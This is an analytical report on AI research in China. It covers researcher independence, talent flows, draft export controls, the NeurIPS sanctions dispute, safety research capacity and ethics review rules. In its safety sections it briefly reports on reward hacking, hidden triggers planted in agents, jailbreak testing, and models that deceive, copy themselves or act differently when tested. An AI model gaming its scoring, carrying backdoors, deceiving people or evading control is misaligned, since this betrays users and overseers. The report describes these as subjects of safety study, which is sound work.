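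Lingua Sinica gives a similar impression of what staff will say to visitors. Some of the meetings were in company conference rooms, where sensitive questions were out of place, and relations with the internet regulator came up only in a late-night conversation. These were short visits to companies that wanted to look good, so they are weak evidence of how people argue among themselves.

American companies have been no better at protecting research independence in some well-known cases. Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

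Outsiders are in a better position, and open release helps them a great deal. Many people credited reinforcement learning that rewards a model for right answers with teaching models new ways to reason. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), mostly at Tsinghua University, tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared versions of open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen, with and without the training. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the versions without it solved more problems when given many attempts. This suggests that the training mostly helped models find answers already within their reach.

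They could not have done this with a model available only as a chatbot, because they needed the version from before the training. Many others build on the same models. In September 2025, 63 per cent of the new modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were built on a Chinese one, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Most of these modifications have nothing to do with criticism, but through them thousands of people outside the companies have learned how the models work in practice.

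### Who stays to teach

Liu Zhiyuan objected when a company's recruiter urged students in his group to give up their degrees and start work immediately. He told China Newsweek that companies and universities needed a healthier relationship and should not drain the pond to catch the fish. Recruiters now also come to campus as students finish their degrees. At recent thesis defences in Tsinghua's computer science department, one company's recruiter brought flowers for students it had already hired.

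Liu has a commercial interest in this question because he co-founded ModelBest, an AI model start-up that grew out of his laboratory and competes for the same students. His objection is still reasonable. A doctoral student who leaves early earns a salary sooner but may lose the qualification needed to become a professor later. The company gets a researcher a year or two earlier, and the university bears most of the loss.

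American companies recruit students early as well. China Newsweek reports that in 2024 and 2025 Google, Meta and OpenAI together hired more than a hundred young people who had not finished university. Ahmed and colleagues found that the share of new AI PhDs in the United States who went to companies rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. In the two Tsinghua groups described earlier, 15 of 22 graduates (68 per cent) went to companies. The groups are tiny and include people without doctorates, but nothing in these figures suggests that Chinese companies take an unusually large share.

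Universities can lose most of their graduates and still have enough teachers. If a professor trains 30 doctoral students over a career, only one needs to become a professor for the number of professors to stay the same. If a third stay in research, there are ten candidates for that one post. Universities are harmed if the best candidates all leave, or if companies hire established professors. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) found that after AI professors left North American universities for companies, fewer students from those universities founded AI start-ups.

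Nobody seems to have counted such departures in China. Some people go the other way, as Zhang and Yang did when they took posts at Peking University. Both had worked with ByteDance or been selected by it, so they can teach students things about large models that few career academics know.

### Universities and state laboratories as alternatives

A researcher who wants to avoid the companies but stay in China will usually end up working for the state in some form. Most leading universities are public, and central or local government pays for most of the large independent laboratories.

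State-backed laboratories generally have more chips than a university department and no product to ship. Some also release their work. Meinhardt and colleagues list the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence among the developers of open models. But the director or the government often chooses the laboratory's mission. At the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, where Zhang worked before ByteDance, all six divisions served one scientist's theory of intelligence. Most companies wouldn't make such an unusual bet, so the institute adds variety to Chinese research as a whole, but a junior researcher there may still have little choice.

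Government ties can also cut a laboratory off from foreign suppliers. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to it.

University professors have the most say over what they study. They are limited by money, chips and the six-year race for a permanent post, which rewards steady publication and makes slow, risky projects hard to justify. Since 2022 the education ministry has also encouraged "organised research", in which universities direct teams towards national priorities. Communist Party committees lead public universities, and professors can't assume they will be able to publish a paper on a politically sensitive subject. In 2020 two universities posted notices, later removed, that papers on the origin of Covid-19 needed central government approval.

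Most AI research is far less sensitive than that. The government has no obvious view on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new, so the Tsinghua team could question a popular belief about it without political risk. A study of how Chinese models answer questions about human rights would carry that risk, whoever employed the author.

Company researchers have to satisfy the state as well as their employer. Before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public, a company must register it with the authorities and submit a safety self-assessment of more than 100 pages, according to Lawfare, an American site on law and security. By the end of 2025, 748 services had done so. The rules don't cover research that never becomes a public service, so a university laboratory can experiment with models that a company couldn't launch.

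### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, including methods for large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final version yet.

One requirement took effect immediately. Until the new list is final, anyone who exports a listed technology must first register and give the recipient, country, intended use and expected value. This applies to selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad and letting a foreign owner take control of the company that holds it, including exports already under way.

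The draft treats ways of sharing AI very differently, as the commerce ministry explained to Xinhua:

| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open-source release or papers | outside the controls |
| New open-source release of a restricted AI technology | automatic licence |
| Joint research that uses foreign resources | automatic licence |
| Use through an app, website or programming interface | outside the controls |
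| Installing a restricted model on computers abroad | licence, automatic in some lower-risk cases |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | export banned |

The draft controls wouldn't affect Kimi K3, which is already public. If Moonshot's next model used a restricted technique, the company would need a licence to release it openly, but officials say they would grant one almost as soon as the company applied. The safety organisation Concordia AI (2026) calls the controls "not the end of open weight".

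财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 23 October, and that MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, both for open release and for licensing abroad. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls this state approval, which may overstate what the companies needed, since the announcement requires only registration. But if companies come to treat registration as permission, they may wait for it before releasing anything.

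The rules are less clear for academic papers. The draft exempts methods already published in a paper, but the ministries don't explain what happens when someone publishes a restricted method for the first time. A paper transfers no ownership and grants no licence, so it probably doesn't need registering under the interim rule, although the commerce ministry can add other cases. Security researchers have more reason to worry, because the draft would restrict AI methods for finding software vulnerabilities, and a ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code could make it risky to publish a detailed study of how such a system works.

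Even a simple procedure may be more trouble for a professor than for a company. DeepSeek can pay lawyers to decide whether a technique is on the list, while a doctoral student with a deadline may leave out the doubtful part. The commerce ministry says it consulted research institutes as well as industry bodies and major companies, and that most listed technologies have specific technical thresholds. Clear thresholds would help, particularly if they are high enough to exempt anything a university could afford to build.

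Officials could also take the stricter step of no longer granting licences automatically. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possible limits on foreign access to the most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks Beijing is making clear that it can close off open models, though it isn't doing so now. If it did, foreign start-ups and research institutions that rely on those models would lose a great deal, and so would Chinese researchers at companies, because their freedom to publish would depend on officials as well as managers.

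### The dispute over NeurIPS

Governments can also affect where researchers publish. On 23 March 2026 the NeurIPS organisers issued a handbook that linked to a broad American database of sanctioned entities, implying that those entities and their collaborators could not take part. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the database included dozens of Chinese organisations, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* also names Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

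The China Association for Science and Technology, a government-affiliated body, stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS. It accused the conference of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). The China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit papers.

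The organisers soon retreated from the rule. *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that at least six scholars had by then said publicly that they had declined to help run the review of papers. That article and *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an account on a personal website, both say the Association would stop counting papers from the 2026 conference when it assessed researchers. Neither is a strong source, and it is unclear whether the Association reversed this decision after the organisers retreated.

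The American list would have excluded Huawei's staff because of their employer, while the Chinese response mattered more to academics, who need grants to travel and good evaluations to keep their jobs. A ByteDance researcher could have ignored the Chinese response more easily, since the company can pay for the flight and decide on promotions without the Association's opinion.

The dispute may also distort the next measurement of the stay rate. If some researchers in China sent their best work elsewhere in 2026, the NeurIPS author list will include fewer of them, and the rate could fall even if no one left the country.

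### Is a researcher freer outside the companies?

On most technical questions, I think a university researcher in China is more independent than one at a platform. A professor can study a subject with no commercial value and publish a result that makes ByteDance look bad. But university researchers have much less computing power, a disadvantage that open-weight models reduce but don't remove. The independence of researchers at a state-backed laboratory is harder to judge because so much depends on its director.

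Leaving a company doesn't make researchers more independent of the government, and may make them less so. A professor depends on public money and official evaluations for almost everything, while ByteDance has its own income and reasons to publish.

Researchers can escape a bad employer by changing jobs, as Zhang did, and a professor who can't get chips can go to Tencent. But moving between Chinese employers doesn't help someone whose problem is with the state, and researchers important enough to fall under the new travel limits may not be free to look for work abroad.

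## What it does to AI safety research in China

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI, including misuse (such as help with making weapons), loss of human control, and behaviour that developers did not intend. The choice between a professor's freedom to pick research topics and a company's access to chips matters a great deal in this field, because some of the research has no commercial value and some is hard to do without the most capable models.

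Nobody seems to have counted the AI safety researchers in China. The group is hard to define because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and regulators mostly use it for controlling information. A company may employ many people to filter out politically sensitive answers, but that work alone isn't AI safety research.

### Papers, research groups and people

The best substitute for a headcount is a database kept by Concordia AI in Beijing. It covers frontier-model safety papers to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. The table's first two figures come from Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and the other two are Concordia counts given in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

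| Period | Papers a month |
|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 |
| June 2025 | about 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

Concordia published a new edition of its report in July 2026. *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about a visit that month, uses Concordia's data and puts Chinese output at 50 to 60 papers a month by the middle of the year. The host, Nathan Labenz, guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred.

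Chinese safety papers nearly quadrupled in the two years to April 2026, while the number of papers accepted at NeurIPS took three years to double. Safety has therefore probably grown as a share of Chinese AI research. But some of the growth may come from how Concordia counts papers. It leaves out safety papers on smaller models, so a professor's 2022 papers on attacks against image classifiers would not be counted, but their current papers on the same attacks against large models would be.

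For the 2024 edition, Concordia also looked for the groups behind the papers. It listed every group with at least one researcher who was among the last two or three authors, the ones who usually guide the work, on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified. At least seven were at universities, including Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. One was the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Two were Microsoft's Asian research arm and ByteDance's Responsible AI team, whose researchers were in the United States. As far as the list shows, no Chinese company had a leading safety group inside China in early 2024. According to EconoTimes, the groups were still mostly at universities in 2026.

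The paper counts allow only a very rough estimate of how many people do this research. At 57 papers a month, Chinese authors would write about 680 a year. If we guess that each paper has six authors and each author appears on two papers, that makes about 2,000 people, or 4 per cent of the 52,000 AI researchers counted in China in 2024. Many of them would be students who write one safety paper and move on, and some would be outside China, so the number who work mainly on safety in China may well be in the hundreds.

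### ByteDance's new department

On 13 October 2026 The Paper, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, described an internal email announcing a safety department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness inside ByteDance's Seed division. The department's head, Yan Lin, reports to Wu Yonghui, who runs Seed, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). The department takes in members of the Responsible AI team and some employees from the team that works on chat.

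The department will write specifications for how models should behave, test their safety, train them to follow the specifications, build safeguards and monitor risks. The email particularly mentions the problem of keeping AI agents within what people intended and authorised them to do, and the risk that advanced models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

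A day later Seed advertised for ten researchers worldwide. According to 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026), their work includes finding better safety methods for every stage of training and having models attack and defend against each other automatically. They will also look for training methods that generalise to dangers nobody has foreseen, and for ways to detect such dangers, block them and trace their causes.

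Seed promised the new team computing power and other resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The promise could matter more than the ten posts, because Zhang Chi found that the fastest chips at Seed went to the people training the main models. But Seed gave no figure, and if "comparable" means as many chips per researcher, a small team would still get only a small part of the total.

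Ten posts would be 1 per cent of a technical staff of 1,000, though Seed's actual headcount is unknown. Seed's main campus scheme for 2027 has about 100 places, ten times as many. The department will also include people who transferred, but their number is unknown too.

ByteDance could double its safety staff and add hardly anyone to the field in China. The transfers add nobody to safety research if they were already doing it. The chat employees may add to it, depending on what they did before. The ten recruits may not all work in China, because Seed advertised the posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California.

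Because the department reports to Wu, the head of Seed, its safety researchers can influence a model while it is being trained, which outsiders can't do. But Wu is also responsible for making the models more capable, and ByteDance hasn't described any way for the department to appeal to someone above him if he wants to release something it considers unsafe. The email does include a promise of more work with outside researchers and independent evaluators.

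Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) repeats The Paper's statement that Seed will be the first frontier AI laboratory in China with a department of this kind. The claim is plausible if it covers only companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also trains large models, already had a safety programme, though perhaps not a separate department.

ByteDance has another new department with "safety" in its name. It grew out of a global data team and sits alongside Seed in the company's structure. The work described in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is mainly finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data, so its staff probably shouldn't count as safety researchers.

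### What other companies do

Other Chinese developers do some safety work without having announced a safety department. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. It also reported that Moonshot had curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks and that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages.

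DeepSeek has a commercial reason to prevent reward hacking, since an agent that fakes its results is a bad product. Companies have less reason to pay for work on biological misuse, which hardly any customer will notice. In its recruitment post, Seed says that safety determines whether a model can be deployed at scale. That is probably a sincere reason to invest, but it favours safety research that helps deployment.

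Platforms also work with universities. By 2024 researchers from Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI had shown that attackers could plant hidden triggers in agents that shop online or use software tools. Employees of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, wrote most of an international standard for testing the security of language models. None of these companies publishes how many people it employs on safety.

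Companies' disclosures about their models are easier to count. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, checked 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, 31 releases had safety results for that specific model, and only nine had them by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813.

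The 3.6 per cent figure makes the companies look worse than they are in one respect, because many of the 857 models must be minor variants or old models with few dangerous abilities. The Cognitive Revolution gives a more favourable figure: five of ten companies publish safety evaluations. Both figures can be right, since a company counts among the five if it publishes a single evaluation. The companies have less excuse for having only nine results available by launch. They may have tested other models privately, but users who wanted to know about a new model's risks usually had no published results to read.

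In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, found that Z.ai had joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in sharing more than most companies about how they assess risks. Its reviewers still thought that all four companies' disclosures fell short.

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), based on visits and conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, reports that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not a research priority. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Seed announced its department three months later, which fits the argument in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) that the industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow. But Seed is only one company, and its department is less than two months old.

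### What Concordia's risk monitor found

Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which puts models from many developers through the same tests and gives each model one score for dangerous capabilities and another for safety. Models that are more capable and less safe get a higher Risk Index.

The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers and four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Some tests measure knowledge or skill, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Others measure how often a model refuses harmful questions, or whether it still refuses when someone uses one of 31 jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards). For loss of control, Concordia relies partly on a test of honesty, because a model that misleads people about its abilities or intentions would be harder to control.

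The highest Risk Index for any model rose over the previous year by 17 per cent for chemical weapons and 50 per cent for loss of control, and the increases for the other two risks were in between. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that models which reason at length before answering were far more capable than others but about as safe. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had stable, low indices for all four risks.

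The Chinese results varied by company. The risk indices for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons rose early and then fell for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen. Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply on biological risk. The two start-ups, DeepSeek and MiniMax, therefore improved along with Alibaba, while Tencent, which has far more money and staff than either start-up, got worse on one measure. The evidence is thin, but it does not support the idea that concentrating talent in the largest platforms makes models safer.

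Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Companies can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse more requests, much as they already do to satisfy content rules. Keeping an agent under control is a less settled research problem, so a shortage of researchers would probably affect that work first.

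In August Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. Changes in method may account for part of the rise, since Concordia had launched a second version of the platform in July.

The monitor can't show how many people worked on a model's safety. A good score also means less for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

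### Do two companies account for the American lead?

Labenz accepts that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the best American ones, but he thinks much of the reported difference between the countries would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were excluded.

The 2025 monitor gives him some support. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks, and loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, from the American company xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also praises Anthropic's evaluations and OpenAI's external testing, though it criticises Anthropic for weakening its commitments to pause development.

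Labenz's other source supports him less well. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American safety organisation, finds OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to jailbreak, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok easier, and Chinese models easier still. On jailbreaks, then, a smaller gap remains even without the two leaders. Removing the best two companies from one side and none from the other would also shrink almost any gap. (Anthropic sponsors the podcast, but Gleave and Concordia reached their rankings separately.)

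If Labenz is mostly right, the safety of a country's models depends heavily on what a few companies decide. Google and xAI can also pay high salaries and buy huge numbers of chips, yet their models are easier to jailbreak. ByteDance's department could therefore matter more than expected for its size, if the company lets it influence what Seed releases.

### Does pay for capability work starve safety research?

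One view is that companies draw people away from safety research by paying so much for work on making models more capable. Safety research requires many of the same skills. Alignment, or getting a model to do what people want, was the most common subject of Chinese safety papers in 2024. Much of that work grew out of training methods that companies also use to make chatbots useful. A student who has written a thesis on alignment can easily take a highly paid post-training job at ByteDance. Nobody seems to have published what safety jobs in China pay.

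Liu Zhiyuan's laboratory at Tsinghua shows how this could happen. It was one of the 11 safety groups on Concordia's 2024 list, and ByteDance recruits from it. But the laboratory works on many subjects, and nobody has published how many of the graduates who joined ByteDance in 2026 had studied safety or what they do now.

The paper counts are evidence against the view that high pay is severely limiting AI safety research in China. The best graduate pay packages roughly quadrupled between 2024 and 2026, and the number of safety papers per month grew nearly as much. If high pay were having that effect, the number of papers should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly than in the rest of AI research.

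A weaker version of the claim still holds, because students write many of the papers before they choose a job. The number of papers could keep rising for years even if nearly all their authors left safety research when they graduated. The field would then have many beginners but few experienced researchers. Concordia's database lists authors by name, so researchers could check how many of the people who wrote safety papers in 2024 were still writing them two years later, and look up where the others work.

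Even when platforms hire for safety research, they can draw people away from universities. If all ten of Seed's recruits came from the groups on the 2024 list, each group would lose about one person. That would do little harm if the recruits were new graduates who would have left anyway, but more if they were the professors who supervise everyone else, and Seed is advertising for top researchers.

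### Does safety research need a company's models?

The opposing view is that researchers can do the most important safety work only inside companies, because companies have the frontier models and the chips. Triolo, who wrote the safety-testing part of the WAIC report, gives a good technical reason. To test a model thoroughly, researchers need saved versions from different points in training, records of the activity inside the network, and knowledge of how the developer trained it, as well as the model's answers to questions. Triolo thinks laboratories that build frontier models acquire skills that are hard to learn by testing from outside.

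Work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, shows the effect of limited access. In 2024 Concordia found little Chinese work on interpreting frontier models, partly because researchers mostly studied smaller ones. Such papers are becoming more common, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Open-weight models have probably helped.

University researchers can study a lot from outside AI companies. The papers Labenz discusses cover whether a model can copy itself to another computer, whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and how they deceive people. A group can investigate all of these with an open-weight model, and Chinese companies supply some of the best open-weight models.

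Outsiders can't easily change how a company trains its model. At an event around the Shanghai conference, Chinese researchers presented a way to confine dangerous abilities to certain parts of a model, which a developer could then remove or switch off. American researchers had worked on a similar idea with Anthropic. Making the method work at full scale would require access to a company's training run or to a state-backed laboratory with a similar supply of chips.

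Several people in Chinese AI told Graylin and colleagues that American chip controls harm safety because developers short of computing power cut back on testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so. A company short of chips may well cut safety research before it cuts the training of its main model, but basic tests need far less computing power than training. Concordia's monitor currently covers 47 frontier models, though Concordia doesn't train any itself. A lack of chips is therefore a poor excuse for publishing no test results.

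This evidence supports company research most strongly for new training methods and for controlling agents, and least for independent testing. A company can test its own models in more depth than anyone else, but it has reasons to keep the results private.

### Money and careers outside companies

American safety research developed largely in non-profits, where a few people could persuade one wealthy donor to support an unpopular idea for years. Labenz found no comparable sector in China. The people doing similar work there are mostly professors, who depend on universities for their jobs and promotions. One professor who had published a lot on AI safety told him that colleagues did not talk over lunch about how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and asked whether Americans really did.

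Concordia shows that an organisation outside universities and big companies can do this work in China. It publishes scores for Chinese models in Chinese and English, including unflattering ones, apparently without difficulty. But a graduate who wants to work on safety can't count on finding many employers like it.

Established professors don't seem to have damaged their careers by studying safety. In eight of the 11 groups on the 2024 list, a researcher guiding the safety work had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or ranked in the top 2 per cent of their field by citations. Most of them probably earned those distinctions with other research. A junior academic with six years to win a permanent post takes a bigger risk in choosing a subject that may be slow to produce results.

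Nobody appears to have published a reliable total for Chinese spending on safety research. Experts in China were already discussing a minimum level of funding for it in 2024. EconoTimes points out that broad donation figures don't show how much reaches independent researchers. Ordinary science grants are small compared with company pay. One graduate on 6 million yuan costs as much each year as 48 of the standard grants mentioned earlier.

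In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI launched a safety hub modelled on Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which each house researchers from different organisations. Tsinghua wants to send its students abroad and bring foreign researchers to Beijing, and a European professor on the hub's founding board is moving there. If the hub offers paid posts, it could keep in safety research some graduates who would otherwise take platform jobs. Its budget and staff numbers don't seem to be public.

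State-backed institutes are the other main option. Shanghai AI Laboratory studies interpretability and the safety of robots and of AI used in science. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that a model's capability and safety should increase at the same rate, and Labenz found few people in China who dispute that safety is behind. In Beijing, Zeng Yi's Institute of AI Safety and Governance works on catastrophic risks and has built its own tests.

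### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of these institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. Its founders call it China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, America and other countries, though it is a network rather than a laboratory. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its members as leading universities, government-backed research centres and research groups under the industry ministry, and doesn't list any of the large platforms.

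The association mainly represents China in international discussions, and it also advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself in 2025, although members such as Shanghai AI Laboratory did. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its experts include Andrew Yao, the founder of the Yao Class. Singer and colleagues found that it had the government's support, but they think Beijing mostly wanted a voice abroad.

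The association has probably created very few research jobs, but it may help safety researchers by giving their subject official standing, which matters to people whose careers depend on universities and the state. At the 2025 World AI Conference it hosted the event's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Three months later, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, still saw obstacles to turning its ambitions into influence.

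By July 2026 Triolo thought the wider network of laboratories, institutes and standards bodies was maturing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, also belongs to the association. CAICT has invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

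Triolo considers Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, but found little public evidence that it can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release. The laboratory also develops its own models, which gives companies a reason not to volunteer theirs.

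## Who sets the ethical norms researchers work by

A safety test protects people only if developers treat a bad result as a reason to change or delay a model. Researchers could learn that attitude from the law, their employer or their profession, which includes their teachers, the papers they read and the people they meet at conferences. Chinese law now sets out which ethical questions organisations should ask about an AI project but mostly leaves the answers to them. Employers therefore probably influence daily work most, while many of the methods come from the profession, often from abroad.

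### How the ethics review works

In April 2026 China's industry ministry and nine other government departments published measures on ethics review for AI, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports. The measures took effect immediately. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), they cover research and development in China that may create risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

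Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that work on AI have to set up ethics committees. The draft measures required this only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). However, the measures refer back to general rules from 2023, under which AI organisations need a committee if their research touches ethically sensitive areas, according to Global Times. An organisation without a suitable committee can also commission an outside service centre to do the review.

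The project's leader applies before the work starts, describing the algorithms, data, funding and expected users, and explaining how the team would handle the risks. The committee then considers six matters:

- whether the benefits to people justify the risks
- whether the data or design could lead to discrimination
- whether users can control the system and intervene
- whether the developers explain how it works and what could go wrong
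- whether their records allow someone to trace responsibility
- whether they protect private data

| Procedure | When it applies | Who reviews | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | projects with ethical risks | at least five committee members | 30 days |
| Simplified | everyday levels of risk, small changes, routine follow-up | at least two members | set by the committee |
| Emergency | public emergencies | the committee | 72 hours |
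| Expert re-examination | three listed types of project | outside experts, after the committee | a further 30 days |

The committee can approve a project, refuse it, or ask for changes and review it again. (Geopolitechs translates the last option as "approval after modification", but the official Chinese text requires another review.) If the committee refuses, it must give reasons, and the project leader has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the grounds are good enough, the committee has seven working days to make a new decision. The measures provide no appeal to anyone outside the committee. After approving a project, the committee normally checks it at least once a year and can suspend or end it.

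Outside experts also review three types of project: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at stake. Local government or a ministry organises this review, and the committee bases its final decision on the experts' opinion.

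However, a project can skip the expert review if it already has to register, for example as a generative AI service, and that process covers ethics. A public chatbot such as ByteDance's Doubao could therefore influence millions of people without that review, though it still has to satisfy the internet regulator.

The list of projects for expert review doesn't include weapons or loss of human control. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might get expert review only because it could also sway public opinion.

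The review also has a political purpose. CSET's introduction to its translation of the draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes the committees' job as confirming that technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A strict committee might protect users from discrimination or officials from criticism.

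### How many companies have a committee

*创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (夏, 王 and 葛, 2026) reports the best available survey, which covered 313 Chinese organisations between May and July 2024. Only 17 of the 89 companies (19 per cent) had an ethics committee, compared with 87 per cent of universities. Thirteen of those 17 committees had fewer than the seven members the 2023 rules require, so only four companies had a committee with enough members.

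The survey covered only organisations that had received national funding for biomedical and health research, and large AI companies may do better. It also came before the 2026 measures. Still, it suggests that a general duty to review research doesn't quickly produce reviewers. All but five of the companies said they assessed the ethical risks of their work, which means many evidently claimed to do this without a committee.

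Committees also lack detailed standards, so for now each has to decide for itself how much user control or transparency is enough. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a trial of AI ethics review in provincial-level regions that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The trial's aims include writing more than five standards and building a database of risk cases, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026).

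The measures contain no new fines and refer officials to existing laws on data, cybersecurity and science. They require committees to be able to work independently, but the organisation seeking approval for a project also provides the committee's staff, offices and money.

### What companies have promised

Companies have also made voluntary commitments, with considerable official help. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, according to the policy database AGORA's entry, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024).

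The companies promised to create safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and can't do, and support safety research. Singer (2025) shows in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the text closely resembles the commitments leading Western developers made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments.

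The main difference is that the Chinese commitments lack red lines. Companies that signed in Seoul agreed to define risks they would not accept and to say what they would do if a model reached them. The Chinese commitments put more weight on protecting data and infrastructure. Without red lines, a company can keep a promise to test its models and still release one that does badly on the tests.

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which led these commitments, works under the guidance of the industry ministry, so they aren't purely the industry's own. Singer points out that an earlier AIIA pledge helped form the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies may therefore sign partly because they expect the promises to become law.

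At the World AI Conference in July 2025, the organisers presented a slightly wider version that included a commitment to international cooperation, which appears in CAICT's bilingual text. Elmgren and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek was missing from this second round, but its absence may mean little because it is unclear whether the organisers had asked every company to sign again.

In early February 2026, 13 companies signed separate AIIA commitments on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The signatories' names and exact promises are much less publicized than those of 2024. An industry ministry official called for stronger self-regulation at the AIIA's meeting on 3 February, but SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) doesn't mention the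 agent commitments.

In July, 31 companies signed another pact, this one on how AI agents collect and use personal data. They included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud business, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

Outsiders know little about whether companies keep these promises. Some, including DeepSeek, have reportedly described their own progress on the 2024 commitments. CAICT tests models independently, but it removes the companies' names before publishing the results. Early in 2026 it found that agents running on users' devices rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. Readers can't tell whether those agents came from companies that had signed the commitments.

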